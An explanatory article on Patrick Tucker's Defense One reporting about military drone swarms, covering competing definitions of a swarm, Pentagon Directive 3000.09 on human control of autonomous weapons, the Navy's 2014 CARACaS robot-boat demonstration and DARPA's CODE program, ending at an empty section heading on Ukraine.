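# Patrick Tucker's Reporting on Military Drone Swarms

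## Patrick Tucker's beat and what counts as a drone swarm

Patrick Tucker is an American journalist who covers military technology as science and technology editor of Defense One, a trade publication for people who work in or around US defense. Earlier he spent nine years as deputy editor of The Futurist, a magazine about forecasting. He also wrote *The Naked Future*, a 2014 book about a world in which data makes people's behavior predictable.

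Tucker has written about groups of robotic vehicles since 2014, when he reported on a Navy trial of self-steering boats on the James River in Virginia. He later covered CODE, a program for drones that keep cooperating when radio jamming cuts their links. It was run by DARPA, which funds early military research in the United States. In May 2018 he wrote about a criminal gang that had flown drones at an FBI team. His articles in the autumn of 2024 covered Russian strike drones that need less and less steering and a trial of naval drones in Australia. In October 2026, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service would set up its own component of that command. Tucker's Defense One colleague Caroline Houck also covered swarms, reporting the site's 2016 story on Perdix, a surveillance drone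 the size of a soda bottle, *These Swarming Drones Launch from a Fighter Jet’s Flare Dispensers*.

### Strict and loose definitions

People use the word "swarm" for everything from a light show in which hundreds of drones fly a preprogrammed pattern to a group that divides up a job by itself. These groups differ in what information passes between the vehicles and who decides what each one does next. Under the most useful definition, the vehicles in a swarm coordinate with one another and adjust as a group without a person steering each one, though a person may still set the task. The experts whom The Cipher Brief cites add a minimum of three drones and distinguish groups that are swarms "in number only" from those that can cope with changing conditions.

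Bates and Quick (2025) use a much stricter definition in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, an essay for the national-security site War on the Rocks. They imagine a battle between two sides with 500 drones each, and count only the Red side's drones as a swarm. The Blue drones fly scripted formations under a single operator. Each can pick out a nearby enemy and avoid collisions, but the group can't change its plan together when the situation changes. The Red drones pool what they see, assign one drone to each target, and keep a shared picture of the battle over short-range links even after jamming has cut them off from headquarters.

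The difference is in the software. Red's arrangement is what engineers call a distributed system. Many machines regularly synchronize their record of the situation and agree on the next step, so the group keeps working when some machines fail or some messages get lost. Large data centers already work this way. Bates and Quick think better AI on each drone would not be enough, because even clever drones cannot act as one if each has a different picture of the battle.

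| Arrangement | What passes between the vehicles | Who decides | A swarm for Bates and Quick? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light show | Nothing, if the show is fully scripted | The programmer, in advance | No |
| Several pilots with a drone each | Nothing | Each pilot | No |
| One person directing 100 drones | Little; orders come from the operator's station | The operator and central software | No |
| Leader and followers | The leader's position or orders | The lead drone | No |
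| Distributed group | A shared picture of the situation and of who does what | The group, within a task that people set | Yes |

Bates and Quick say they have seen "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere", after interviewing at least a hundred specialists. Their claim deserves some discount because Bates runs a startup that licenses distributed-systems software for national security, and the essay urges the Pentagon to require such software in its contracts. Interviews are also a weak way to rule out secret or foreign work. Ukrainian units have been flying small groups of drones that decide among themselves which attacks first and when, after a person has chosen the target. Those groups meet the ordinary definition of a swarm. Whether they meet the strict one depends on how well the drones maintain a shared picture of the situation once some of them and their communication links start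 to fail.

Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, describes swarms much more loosely. In RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), he treats them as a mix of software and hardware that lets one operator control many vehicles, and calls the current state of the art "Single Operator, Multi-Platform". A 2007 study predicted that one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles. In 2015, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station, and Tollast puts today's figure at 100.

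Like Bates and Quick in War on the Rocks, Tollast finds that swarms have not been used "on any meaningful scale" in Ukraine. The closest case in Tollast's RUSI commentary is Operation Spiderweb, the 2025 raid in which Ukraine sent 117 partly autonomous drones against Russian bombers, and Tollast calls it only "swarm-like". They disagree mainly about whether central control is good enough. Bates and Quick see the operator's station as a single point of failure. Tollast answers that a salvo under one operator can still include drones that change route or turn back when jammed, and that having one team direct tens of long-range drones saves a lot of planning time. An army that waits for collective intelligence would forgo those gains.

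Neither the strict definition nor the loose one works very well for reading news stories. The strict definition excludes nearly everything shown in public. The loose one includes groups whose drones exchange no information, even though communication between drones is what made the experiments new.

### The gang and the FBI hostage team

Tucker's May 2018 Defense One story, *A Criminal Gang Used a Drone Swarm to Obstruct an FBI Hostage Raid*, is a good test of what counts as a swarm. It is based on a talk by Joe Mazel, head of the FBI's operational technology law unit, at a drone-industry conference in Denver. Mazel said that an FBI hostage rescue team had set up a raised observation post on the outskirts of a large US city the previous winter, and that small drones then made "high-speed low passes" at the agents to drive them out. "We were then blind," he said, meaning that the team had lost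 track of its target.

The suspects had expected the FBI and had carried the drones to the area in backpacks. They also used the drones to watch the agents. Mazel said the gang "had people fly their own drones up and put the footage to YouTube", where members with a cellular connection watched it.

So people flew the drones and shared the pictures with others through a public website. The gang was well coordinated, but Mazel's account doesn't mention any drone sending anything to another or choosing its own part in the job. As far as anyone has said, this was a swarm only in the sense that several drones were in one place at one time. It would fail even Tollast's test, since Mazel described no single operator in charge of many drones.

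The word "swarm" appears in Tucker's headline but not in the article or its quotes from Mazel. The article is about criminals who use cheap drones to watch the police, which Mazel called the fastest-growing use of drones in organized crime. One remedy it discusses, a sensible one for a crowd of individually piloted drones, is to make drones that fly beyond their operators' sight broadcast an identity, so that police could connect each aircraft to a real person.

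The Register's *Drone 'swarm' buzzed off FBI surveillance bods, says tech bloke* raised the same doubt at the time. The British technology site took "swarm" to mean many small aircraft under one operator, and thought it more likely that several people had flown two or three drones past the post until the agents decided the gang had spotted them. That is a reasonable guess. Mazel would not say where or when the incident happened, and the published account doesn't include the number of drones.

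### In the loop and on the loop

How a group of drones coordinates doesn't determine who approves an attack. A tightly coordinated swarm might need a person's permission before every shot, while a single crude drone might fire without human approval.

Two phrases dominate the discussion of human control. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each use of force. With a human "on the loop", the machine can act by itself, but a person supervises and can stop it. The difference matters more as the number of vehicles grows. With fifty drones, a person approving every attack has fifty decisions to make, perhaps within seconds, while a supervisor has to notice when one drone is going wrong and needs a working radio link to stop it.

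### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on such weapons avoids both phrases. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its definitions matter more than that sentence, because they determine how much review a weapon gets:

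- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track targets, rank them and time its own shots.
- An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

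Supervised weapons match the idea of a human on the loop. Semi-autonomous weapons come close to a human in the loop, but the operator may select a group of targets, which matters for swarms. The directive's example is "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels." Under that wording, an officer could assign a flotilla to a pack of armed robot boats, let the boats divide up the ships, and still be using a semi-autonomous weapon. An order to attack every ship of a certain type would not qualify, because a general class of targets is not a specific group under the directive.

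Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Among other things, they must check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input. Testing must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is a concern when many machines react to one another.

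The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, along with weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. It also exempts supervised weapons that aim at equipment, not people, and either protect other drones or defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so it does not apply to a surveillance swarm such as Perdix. Early experiments don't normally trigger the review either, because formal development starts later and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests and exercises.

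The directive therefore does not require a person to approve each attack. It also does not ban any type of weapon, although Lawfare describes a widespread belief inside and outside the department that it does. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the text recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups had imagined a secret stock of killer robots, while many insiders thought the policy prohibited autonomous weapons. The confusion persisted in June 2026, when a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", although the text contains no such rule.

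### Revisions since 2012

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. The January 2023 revision was modest. Garamone (2023) wrote in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official Pentagon news item, that the core was unchanged. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for officials and a working group to advise them, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new version did nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons. It also pointed out that a Pentagon official at a briefing that January would not say whether any weapon had ever gone through the 2012 review.

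A bigger change may come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The memorandum calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is closer to a human on the loop than to prior approval. The deadline was September 3, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The requirements described above are those of the 2023 text.

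Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He warned of friendly fire, civilian deaths, and host countries closing their bases to US forces after an accident. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) first reported the letter.

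Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors a narrower repair to the definitions. Tan points out that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous as a matter of policy. The label therefore reflects how people intend to use the weapon, which a change of orders could alter faster than any change of hardware.

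Congress may settle part of this by law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that "appropriate levels" of judgment has never been clearly defined. The bill that the panel approved in the summer of 2026 is meant to define it. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its attack, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets.

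## The Navy's robot boats on the James River, 2014

For two weeks in August 2014, the Office of Naval Research (ONR) ran small boats on Virginia's James River to show that boats without crews could guard a ship. It announced the results in October, a week before the anniversary of the 2000 attack on USS Cole, in which a small boat full of explosives killed 17 sailors. In *Inside the Navy’s Secret Swarm Robot Experiment*, Tucker called the demonstration "a big breakthrough." His account draws on a briefing by Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, the head of ONR, and Robert Brizzolara, the program's manager.

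The exercise was more of a showcase than a trial. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) supplied the control software. According to JPL's *Autonomy and Situational Awareness for UMS*, Klunder's office requested the exercise to show how mature the technology was.

### The exercise

The scenario copied a warship's passage through a narrow strait. A research ship, the Relentless, stood in for the warship, and 13 guard boats escorted it. According to Tucker, a helicopter crew noticed an "enemy" boat getting too close and passed on a warning. The guard boats detected it by radar and infrared, then encircled it, staying close enough together to block any route to the ship. They flashed lights and broadcast warnings over loudspeakers while the Relentless moved safely away. The guard boats had a .50-caliber machine gun and a microwave heat ray between them, but they did not attack.

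Other reporters at the time described a tamer scene. Government Technology's *Navy Debuts Unmanned Robotic Boats with New Swarm Capability*, a reprint from the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, adds that the enemy was a single ship that never moved. The hard part was getting several boats into position together on a river with dozens of other ships and obstacles. People in the helicopter had already decided which vessel was a threat.

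It is also doubtful that all 13 boats steered themselves. Tucker wrote that they were unmanned and showed "an unprecedented degree of autonomy." The Office of Naval Research was more careful in its press release, *The Future Is Now* (2014), writing that "as many as 13" boats ran under "either autonomous or remote control." A photo caption in Defense One's *Navy puts autonomous 'swarmboats' into action* (2014) divides the boats into five unmanned surface vehicles and eight high-speed target boats, a type the Navy normally uses to play the enemy in tests. The Navy's caption to another photo, in Popular Science's *Navy Demonstrates Swarm Of Armed Robot Boats*, describes four of those target boats as "remotely operated" while they move to their blocking positions.

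Brizzolara told Hsu (2014), in *U.S. Navy Tests Robot Boat Swarm to Overwhelm Enemies*, that the novelty was five boats operating together with no one on board. Baker, writing for the trade site Naval Technology, also counted five, working alongside manned and remote-controlled vessels. But the Associated Press reported, in a story The Christian Science Monitor ran as *US Navy unveils fleet of unmanned patrol boats*, that as many as eight "self-guided" boats broke off to surround the threat. Five is the better-supported number because it comes from Brizzolara, who ran the program.

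### What the software did

CARACaS, short for Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing, is a kit of software, circuit boards and sensors that fits almost any small boat. The parts cost about $2,000 per boat, and the Navy already owned the boats. Each boat detects its surroundings with radar and cameras, and the software then chooses a route, a speed and a course of action.

JPL engineers described the design in 2008 in Tech Briefs, a magazine of NASA inventions. A perception engine turns sensor readings into a stored model of the surroundings. A planning engine takes the mission's goals and the vehicle's current state, drafts a plan that meets as many goals as possible, and looks for conflicts, such as two tasks that need the same resource. It repairs those conflicts one at a time, so it can replan quickly when something changes. A behavior engine combines the recommendations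 of several behaviors into one action. If one behavior recommends heading for the intruder and another recommends keeping clear of a passing barge, the engine selects a compromise that is "good enough" for both.

The boats on the James River also pooled their sensor data into one picture of the river's traffic. This is hard because two boats may see the same vessel from different angles and count it twice. But according to Breaking Defense's *Swarm 2*, each boat then chose its own action, and the software had only two behaviors, escort and attack. The boats reacted alike because they ran the same program. By the strict definition that Bates and Quick favor, they had half of what a swarm needs, because they shared a picture of the traffic but didn't decide together which boat would do what.

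### Forty people to one

Tucker cited Klunder as saying that a maneuver that once took 40 people now took one. Klunder appears to have been counting the boats' crews. According to Stars and Stripes, a patrol boat normally carries three or four sailors, so 13 boats would need 39 to 52. The one person still needed was a sailor who oversaw the group and could take over any boat.

That does put fewer people in danger, but it doesn't measure how much work one person can supervise, and it leaves out the helicopter crew who found the target. It also depends on the doubtful count of 13. If five boats steered themselves, then by the same arithmetic autonomy replaced 15 to 20 sailors, and remote control replaced the other boats' crews.

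### The 1995 paper and the flocking rules

Tucker traced the "philosophical history" of swarm robotics to a 1995 paper by James Kennedy, a social psychologist, and Russell Eberhart, an electrical engineer. It introduced particle swarm optimization, a way of searching for the best answer to a mathematical problem. Each "particle" is a candidate answer, as Scholarpedia's *Particle Swarm Optimization* explains, and its position is a set of numbers to try out. At every step the particle changes its velocity and then moves:

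$$v_{\text{new}} = v + 2r_1(p - x) + 2r_2(g - x)$$

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + v_{\text{new}}$$

Here $x$ is the particle's position, $v$ is its velocity, $p$ is the best position it has found, and $g$ is the best position any particle has found. The computer draws $r_1$ and $r_2$ at random between 0 and 1 each time, so the particles don't all take the same path.

Suppose we want to find the number $x$ that minimizes $(x-10)^2$. One particle is at 2 with a velocity of 1. Its best position so far is 4, which scores 36, and the group's best is 8, which scores 4. If the random draws are 0.75 and 0.25, the new velocity is $1 + 2(0.75)(4-2) + 2(0.25)(8-2) = 7$. The particle moves to 9, which scores 1. This is the group's new best position, and it will pull the other particles toward 9 on the next step.

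This rule would be dangerous for steering boats because it draws every particle toward the same spot and does nothing to keep them apart. That is harmless when a position is only a guess at an answer. The rule also doesn't account for a boat's turning circle or stopping distance. An engineer could use such a search to tune a boat's settings, but the 2008 account of CARACaS doesn't mention it. JPL's designers also wanted predictable behavior and hoped to eliminate the undesirable "emergent" behavior that can arise when simple rules interact.

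Craig Reynolds's flocking rules are a closer relative. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate birds without scripting each one's path. As SIGGRAPH's *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* sets out, each simulated bird follows three rules, with the earlier ones taking priority:

1. Avoid collisions with neighbors and obstacles.
2. Match the speed and direction of neighbors.
3. Stay close to the center of nearby neighbors.

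In this model, a position is a physical location, and collisions matter. But a flock has no ship to guard or intruder to surround, so even these rules would cover only a small part of the boats' job.

*Swarms of Pirates* (Vander Hook, Seto and colleagues, 2022) describes how boats running a later version of CARACaS maneuver close together. Each boat broadcasts its position, velocity and operating mode three to ten times a second. When a person orders a formation, each boat plans a path to its place, infers where the others are going, and picks a velocity that avoids a crash. If two boats block each other, one gets priority and the other gives way. Both boats calculate the priority from the same data, so they get the same result.

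Tucker's article is more reliable where it cites a different paper for the mathematics. *Model-predictive asset guarding by team of autonomous surface vehicles* (Raboin, Švec and colleagues, 2015) describes how to plan for robot boats to guard something valuable among hostile and civilian craft. The software simulates how the mission could unfold, estimates how well each division of tasks would work, and assigns tasks accordingly. Tucker stated that this research wasn't directly related to the Navy's experiment. On the history, Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Needs a Driver?* credited Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang, who worked on swarms of machines some years before the 1995 paper.

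### The prefrontal cortex

Tucker wrote that the boats showed behaviors "we associate with the presence of a humanistic pre-frontal cortex", the part of the brain behind the forehead that people use for planning. His reasons were that they weighed the advantages and disadvantages of different routes, changed plans quickly and collaborated perfectly.

The first two points are fair as a loose description of what the planning software does. But a car's navigation system also compares routes and replans after a wrong turn, so these abilities are weak grounds for comparing the software to a prefrontal cortex. The claim of perfect collaboration is harder to support. Brizzolara said two years later that with the 2014 software, all the boats might have chased the first intruder and let a second one through. Klunder had told reporters that the software was "far more developed than just bees," but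 in 2016 Breaking Defense compared the 2014 boats to angry bees and to small children playing soccer who all run after the ball.

### The critics and the trigger

Tucker devoted a good part of his article to people worried about weapons becoming more autonomous. Noel Sharkey, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Sheffield, said of armed drones, "Don't make them fully autonomous." He expected autonomy to spread as fast as the drones had. Sharkey said this to Defense One in May, before the boats went out. Matthew Bolton, a political scientist at Pace University, argued that telling a fighter from a civilian takes a soldier's judgment, which nobody should hand to a machine. He compared autonomous weapons to landmines, which most countries have banned because they kill without direct human control.

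Steven Omohundro, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, thought good design could reduce the danger. He thought competition to build systems faster and less predictable than an enemy's was pushing militaries toward more autonomy, and he warned that hackers who seized such a weapon "could wreak enormous havoc." Paul Scharre and James Marshall of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the military case for cheap uncrewed vehicles, arguing that they can take more risks and that a force with enough of them can lose some and still overwhelm a defense.

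The Navy answered safety concerns by citing three fail-safes. A boat that lost contact would stop, and Brizzolara described two backup systems with independent kill switches. These are sensible protections against a runaway boat, but they protect less against the hacker Omohundro described, who might control the link instead of cutting it. An enemy who could jam the link might also stop the whole escort.

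Tucker's article doesn't say who would decide to fire, which is the fact most relevant to Sharkey's and Bolton's objections. ONR's release stated that a sailor supervising the mission would have to initiate any weapons fire, and Klunder told reporters at the time that there would "always" be a human in the loop. So the boats controlled only their own movement, under human supervision. Readers who had only Tucker's article, with its line about "human presence retreating ever deeper into the background," could easily have assumed that the boats would also decide when to fire.

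The Navy chose to have a human decide when these boats could fire. Smithsonian Magazine attributed this to Directive 3000.09, but the directive contains no such general rule. *Naval Drones ‘Swarm,’ But Who Pulls The Trigger?* (Freedberg, 2014) reports that the Office of Naval Research said it had not yet addressed when to trust a robot with that decision.

### "Fully operational next year"

Tucker reported Klunder's forecast that the system would be fully operational in 2015. He did not include the caveat, which appeared in Defense One's other 2014 story, that the decision to deploy it was not ONR's.

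Two years later, from September 6 to October 3, 2016, ONR ran another demonstration, in which four boats patrolled a harbor-sized stretch of the lower Chesapeake Bay. This time the boats could divide up the work. When an intruder appeared, one boat shadowed it and three stayed on patrol. When a second intruder arrived, another boat shadowed that one, leaving two on patrol. The software now had four behaviors (patrol, classify, track and trail) and could sort friendly vessels from hostile ones by their appearance. A human supervisor could overrule it.

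Defense One's headline *The US Navy’s Autonomous Swarm Boats Can Now Decide What to Attack* (2016) is an overstatement. The boats chose which vessels to follow, but the attack behavior wasn't loaded. Wolf, Rahmani and colleagues (2017), JPL engineers and their partners, wrote that no person had to assign the boats' tasks during the mission, but they were describing patrolling, not weapons. Bolton's objection still applies better to this test than to the one Tucker covered, because software had taken over part of telling friend from foe.

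*Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016), the Office of Naval Research's announcement of the Chesapeake test, describes CARACaS as still "being developed." So the forecast was wrong by at least a year, and the Navy does not appear to have since announced that the escort system entered service with the fleet.

JPL adapted CARACaS for the Navy's high-speed target boats so that one operator could direct a whole mock attack on a warship. The adapted software won a head-to-head competition in 2019 and was entering deployment by the end of the project in December 2020. Vander Hook and colleagues reported that human operators still set safe speeds for the waves and that the maneuvers often broke the normal rules for avoiding other ships. They called the result test-range software "with some promise for real-world use."

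The Navy has since bought many small robot boats, including several hundred of one model, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, according to Defense One (2026). The U.S. Navy's official fact sheet, *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025), still described its use of these boats as experimentation and did not mention CARACaS. According to Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm*, the Navy tested eight small boats under minimal human control using different software, Leviathan, which the Navy also promoted as a way for one operator to manage several vessels.

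## DARPA's CODE program: drones that cooperate under jamming

DARPA's CODE program (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) set out to give existing military drones software to keep working together when jamming cut them off from people and satellite navigation. "Denied" is the military's word for places where an enemy blocks such signals. A Navy robot boat on the James River would stop if it lost contact, but an airplane can't stop in midair, and an enemy would certainly try to jam a radio link if that could end a mission.

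### One operator for six drones

*The US Military Is Building Gangs of Autonomous Flying War Bots*, Tucker's January 2015 article in Defense One, began with the Pentagon's shortage of people to fly its drones. An armed Reaper drone cost about $14 million, compared with $180 million or more for an F-35 fighter, but most of the drones in use against the Islamic State needed two pilots each. DARPA wanted one person to oversee six or more.

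The news that week, which Tucker described as a call for ideas, was an invitation to two technical meetings. DARPA had already asked for formal proposals the previous April, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014). In the announcement behind Tucker's article, *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), DARPA also counted the crew differently, saying that most drones needed a pilot, a sensor operator and a large number of analysts. Six drones under one commander still produce six drones' worth of images, so the promised saving depends on software doing much of the analysts' work too.

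Tucker assured readers that the drones would not fire on people without another person's approval. That fits the announcement, in which the aircraft would recommend actions to a supervisor "who would approve, disapprove or direct the team to collect more data." About sixteen months later, DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016) described a looser arrangement. The software would show the commander a new plan and then, depending on rules set before the mission, either wait for approval or go ahead. DARPA was describing plans for the whole team, such as which drone searches where, and did not say whether the rules could also waive approval for an attack.

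In an example from the 2016 announcement, a commander circles several drones on a screen and says "This is Group 1," then circles part of the map and says "Group 1 search this area." The software divides the area among those drones and reassigns their old tasks to the rest of the team. In flight, the drones share data and assign tasks among themselves. They can also bring in other CODE-equipped drones nearby if the team suffers losses or meets an unexpected threat. Atherton (2019), a writer for the military technology site C4ISRNET, added that they relay one another's messages and help one another navigate when outside signals fail. CODE comes much closer to the strict definition of a swarm than the Navy's 2014 boats did.

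### Heyns's moratoria and Scharre's "flash wars"

Tucker wrote at length about people who worried about such weapons. Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, doubted that governments would keep their promises never to let a robot pull the trigger. He said armed forces first used airplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance, and ruled out attacks because of the harm they expected. They changed their minds once the technology offered an advantage over an enemy. Heyns therefore called on every country to adopt a moratorium on at least the testing, production, transfer and use of lethal autonomous robots until an international framework existed.

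Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, warned of "flash wars", in which autonomous systems on opposing sides react to one another unpredictably and start a conflict. For example, one side's drones might swerve to avoid a collision, the other side's drones might treat the swerve as an attack, and both groups might open fire before any officer notices. Scharre wanted people in the loop for decisions to use force and for movements that could escalate a crisis. He still thought the benefits of more autonomy far outweighed the risks.

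Scharre's safeguard, keeping a person in the loop, requires a working communications link. That makes it difficult to combine with CODE, which DARPA built for times when the link fails.

Human control has a mixed record too. Tucker also cited a 2013 report by Ben Emmerson, another UN special rapporteur, which found that 33 strikes by human-operated drones may have violated international humanitarian law.

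### The hijacking argument

Near the end of the article, Tucker argued that autonomy might make armed drones safer, because an enemy would be less likely to hack the uplink, the radio link that carries orders to the aircraft. He thought the only thing scarier than an armed drone that could do some thinking for itself was a hijacked one. In its announcement, DARPA promised less reliance on high-bandwidth links, smaller crews and aircraft that were harder to destroy, but it did not make Tucker's argument about hacking.

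Tucker has a point about steering. A remotely piloted drone needs a steady stream of commands, and whoever takes over that stream flies the aircraft. A drone that steers itself doesn't need the stream. If it accepts no orders after launch, nobody can hijack it by radio, but its operators can't call it off either.

One short order can send a whole group of CODE drones to a different part of the map, so a forged order could do more damage than one that turns a single aircraft. Authentication, which checks that a message comes from an authorized sender, protects against forgery, and ordinary piloted drones can use it too. Cooperation also adds links between the drones, so an intruder who got one false drone accepted into the team might feed bad targets to all the others.

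Omohundro's warning about hackers who seize a weapon therefore applies to autonomous drones too. Mike Studeman, a retired rear admiral who led the Office of Naval Intelligence, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the most sophisticated defenses now interfere with the commands inside a drone and go after its "actual logic". An autonomous drone has more of that logic on board. Autonomy helps against jamming and closes off one way of stealing a drone, but Tucker doesn't show that it makes the drone safer overall.

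### The Yuma tests

CODE began in simulation. Teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon then flew it on RQ-23 Tigershark drones at China Lake, California, where the software controlled the drones' direction, altitude, speed and sensors. In January 2018, DARPA announced in *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* that Raytheon would complete the software. Program manager Jean-Charles Ledé spoke cautiously about the flights, which had mostly shown that the test equipment and the software framework worked.

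The more demanding trial took place later that year at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Over three weeks of ground and flight tests, up to six live drones and 24 virtual ones stood in for strike aircraft. A human commander gave them their objectives and at first supervised them. The testers then degraded or cut off communications and denied satellite navigation for extended periods. The drones had to navigate, then find and engage targets behind simulated air defenses. Some targets were planned and others "popped up" during the mission. DARPA reported in *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) that the drones kept to the intent of the mission plan and carried on "without live human direction."

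DARPA's announcement didn't include a success rate or the number of targets the drones found, missed or misidentified. It also didn't compare the team with the same aircraft under ordinary control. Four-fifths of the full team was simulated. Mixing live and virtual aircraft is a sensible way to test whether software can divide work among 30 vehicles, but it is weaker evidence that 30 real radios would keep those vehicles in touch under attack. The tests also revealed little about Scharre's flash wars, because the drones faced a simulated air defense rather than a second group of autonomous drones running software unknown to the first side.

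The final demonstration, in February 2019, was smaller. Six Tigersharks took off one by one and flew with as many as 14 virtual aircraft. Over four runs, a team in a small operations center beside the runway switched on virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. According to DARPA (2019), the drones carried out their objectives even with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable. Earlier drones reverted to their last programmed mission when they lost contact, but CODE's could share information and change their response when a new target or threat appeared.

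The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, and the testers scaled the virtual threats down to match. Faster aircraft would leave the software less time to work out a shared plan.

DARPA then handed CODE to Naval Air Systems Command, which buys and supports the Navy's aircraft. The Navy received a library of tested algorithms, not a finished weapon, along with a laboratory for developing the algorithms further. It offered both to the rest of the Defense Department so that other programs could build on the software.

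### A thin link

In the week of the November announcement, Defense One's *The US Military’s Drone Swarm Strategy Just Passed a Key Test* gave a more pessimistic assessment of the Yuma testing. Tucker's authorship is unconfirmed, so the article's claims may not be his.

Two of those claims are poorly supported. The article described years of Pentagon research into finding small gaps in jammed radio spectrum where drones could send short bursts of data, and added, "That's what they demonstrated in Yuma." DARPA's announcement mentions "minimal communication" but nothing about finding gaps in the spectrum. It describes nearly the opposite feat, in which the drones kept going without any contact with the commander. The radios may also have used such gaps, but the announcement isn't evidence that they did.

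The article also stated incorrectly that Pentagon policy requires a human operator to be at least "on-the-loop" for decisions about taking human life. Directive 3000.09 has no such rule. This matters for CODE because an armed drone might attack a pop-up target that appeared after the link was lost. No operator would have selected that target, so the drone would normally count as an autonomous weapon, which the directive subjects to senior review but does not forbid.

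Defense One's main argument holds despite both errors. A drone with only an occasional link to a person may still be able to receive a command, but the article doubted that it could send back enough intelligence over minimal bandwidth for "an informed choice." If it couldn't, a person would technically have approved the attack while knowing very little about it.

In a made-up example, jamming leaves a link that carries 10 kilobits (10,000 bits) a second. A 100-byte message is 800 bits, so it would take 0.08 seconds to send.

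| Message (invented sizes) | Size | Time at 10 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|
| An order, or a short text report | 100 bytes | 0.08 seconds |
| A cropped image of the target | 20 kilobytes | 16 seconds |
| A full image | 1 megabyte | 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes |

The commander's approval takes less than a tenth of a second to send, but a picture takes 13 minutes to arrive. CODE's stated purpose was to attack "highly mobile" targets, and a truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour would travel almost nine kilometers in that time. If six drones shared the link and each sent one image, the last would arrive after 80 minutes.

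### Cropped images and approval in advance

An engineer would naturally try sending less data, but that makes the commander rely more on software. On the hypothetical link, a cropped image arrives in 16 seconds, soon enough to be useful, but software has to choose the crop and may show a military truck clearly while leaving out the ambulance parked beside it. A text report such as "tank, 92 percent confidence" arrives almost at once, but it is worse because the commander can't check the software's conclusion.

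Relays can improve the connection between drones and their operators. Tollast notes in the RUSI commentary that high-definition video from small drones can degrade suddenly after a few kilometers, so other drones or ground vehicles have to rebroadcast it. Newer equipment reaches 10 kilometers and beyond, and most drone attacks in Ukraine take place well within that distance. A poor connection is therefore mainly a problem on long-range missions and under heavy jamming, the conditions DARPA designed CODE for. Even a good connection doesn't fully restore human control, because swarms normally make decisions orders of magnitude faster than people do, as Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*.

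The more radical response is to get the approval before the link fails. In *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, Kryzhanivska (2026) reports a version of this described by Serhii Kupriienko, a co-founder of the drone software company Swarmer. He imagines ten drones ordered to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment in a designated area, which NATO doctrine calls a "kill box". Whoever assigns the task must make sure no civilians are in the area and remains responsible for the result, as with a rocket launcher or other artillery.

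This solves the bandwidth problem, since the commander decides with all the information available at headquarters. It works best for a small area, a short time and a type of target that civilians don't own. But it can't keep the information current. A family may drive into the box after the drones take off, or the tank's crew may climb out and surrender. This also weakens the comparison with artillery, because rockets land soon after somebody fires them at a chosen place, while drones may search for much longer and attack a vehicle that nobody had seen when the commander gave permission.

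Kupriienko acknowledges that an operator can step in when a single drone goes wrong but cannot do so with a swarm, so designers have to prepare the software in advance for lost communications, navigation errors and faulty payloads. If he is right, people can approve a swarm's actions only beforehand.

### Swarm software in Ukraine

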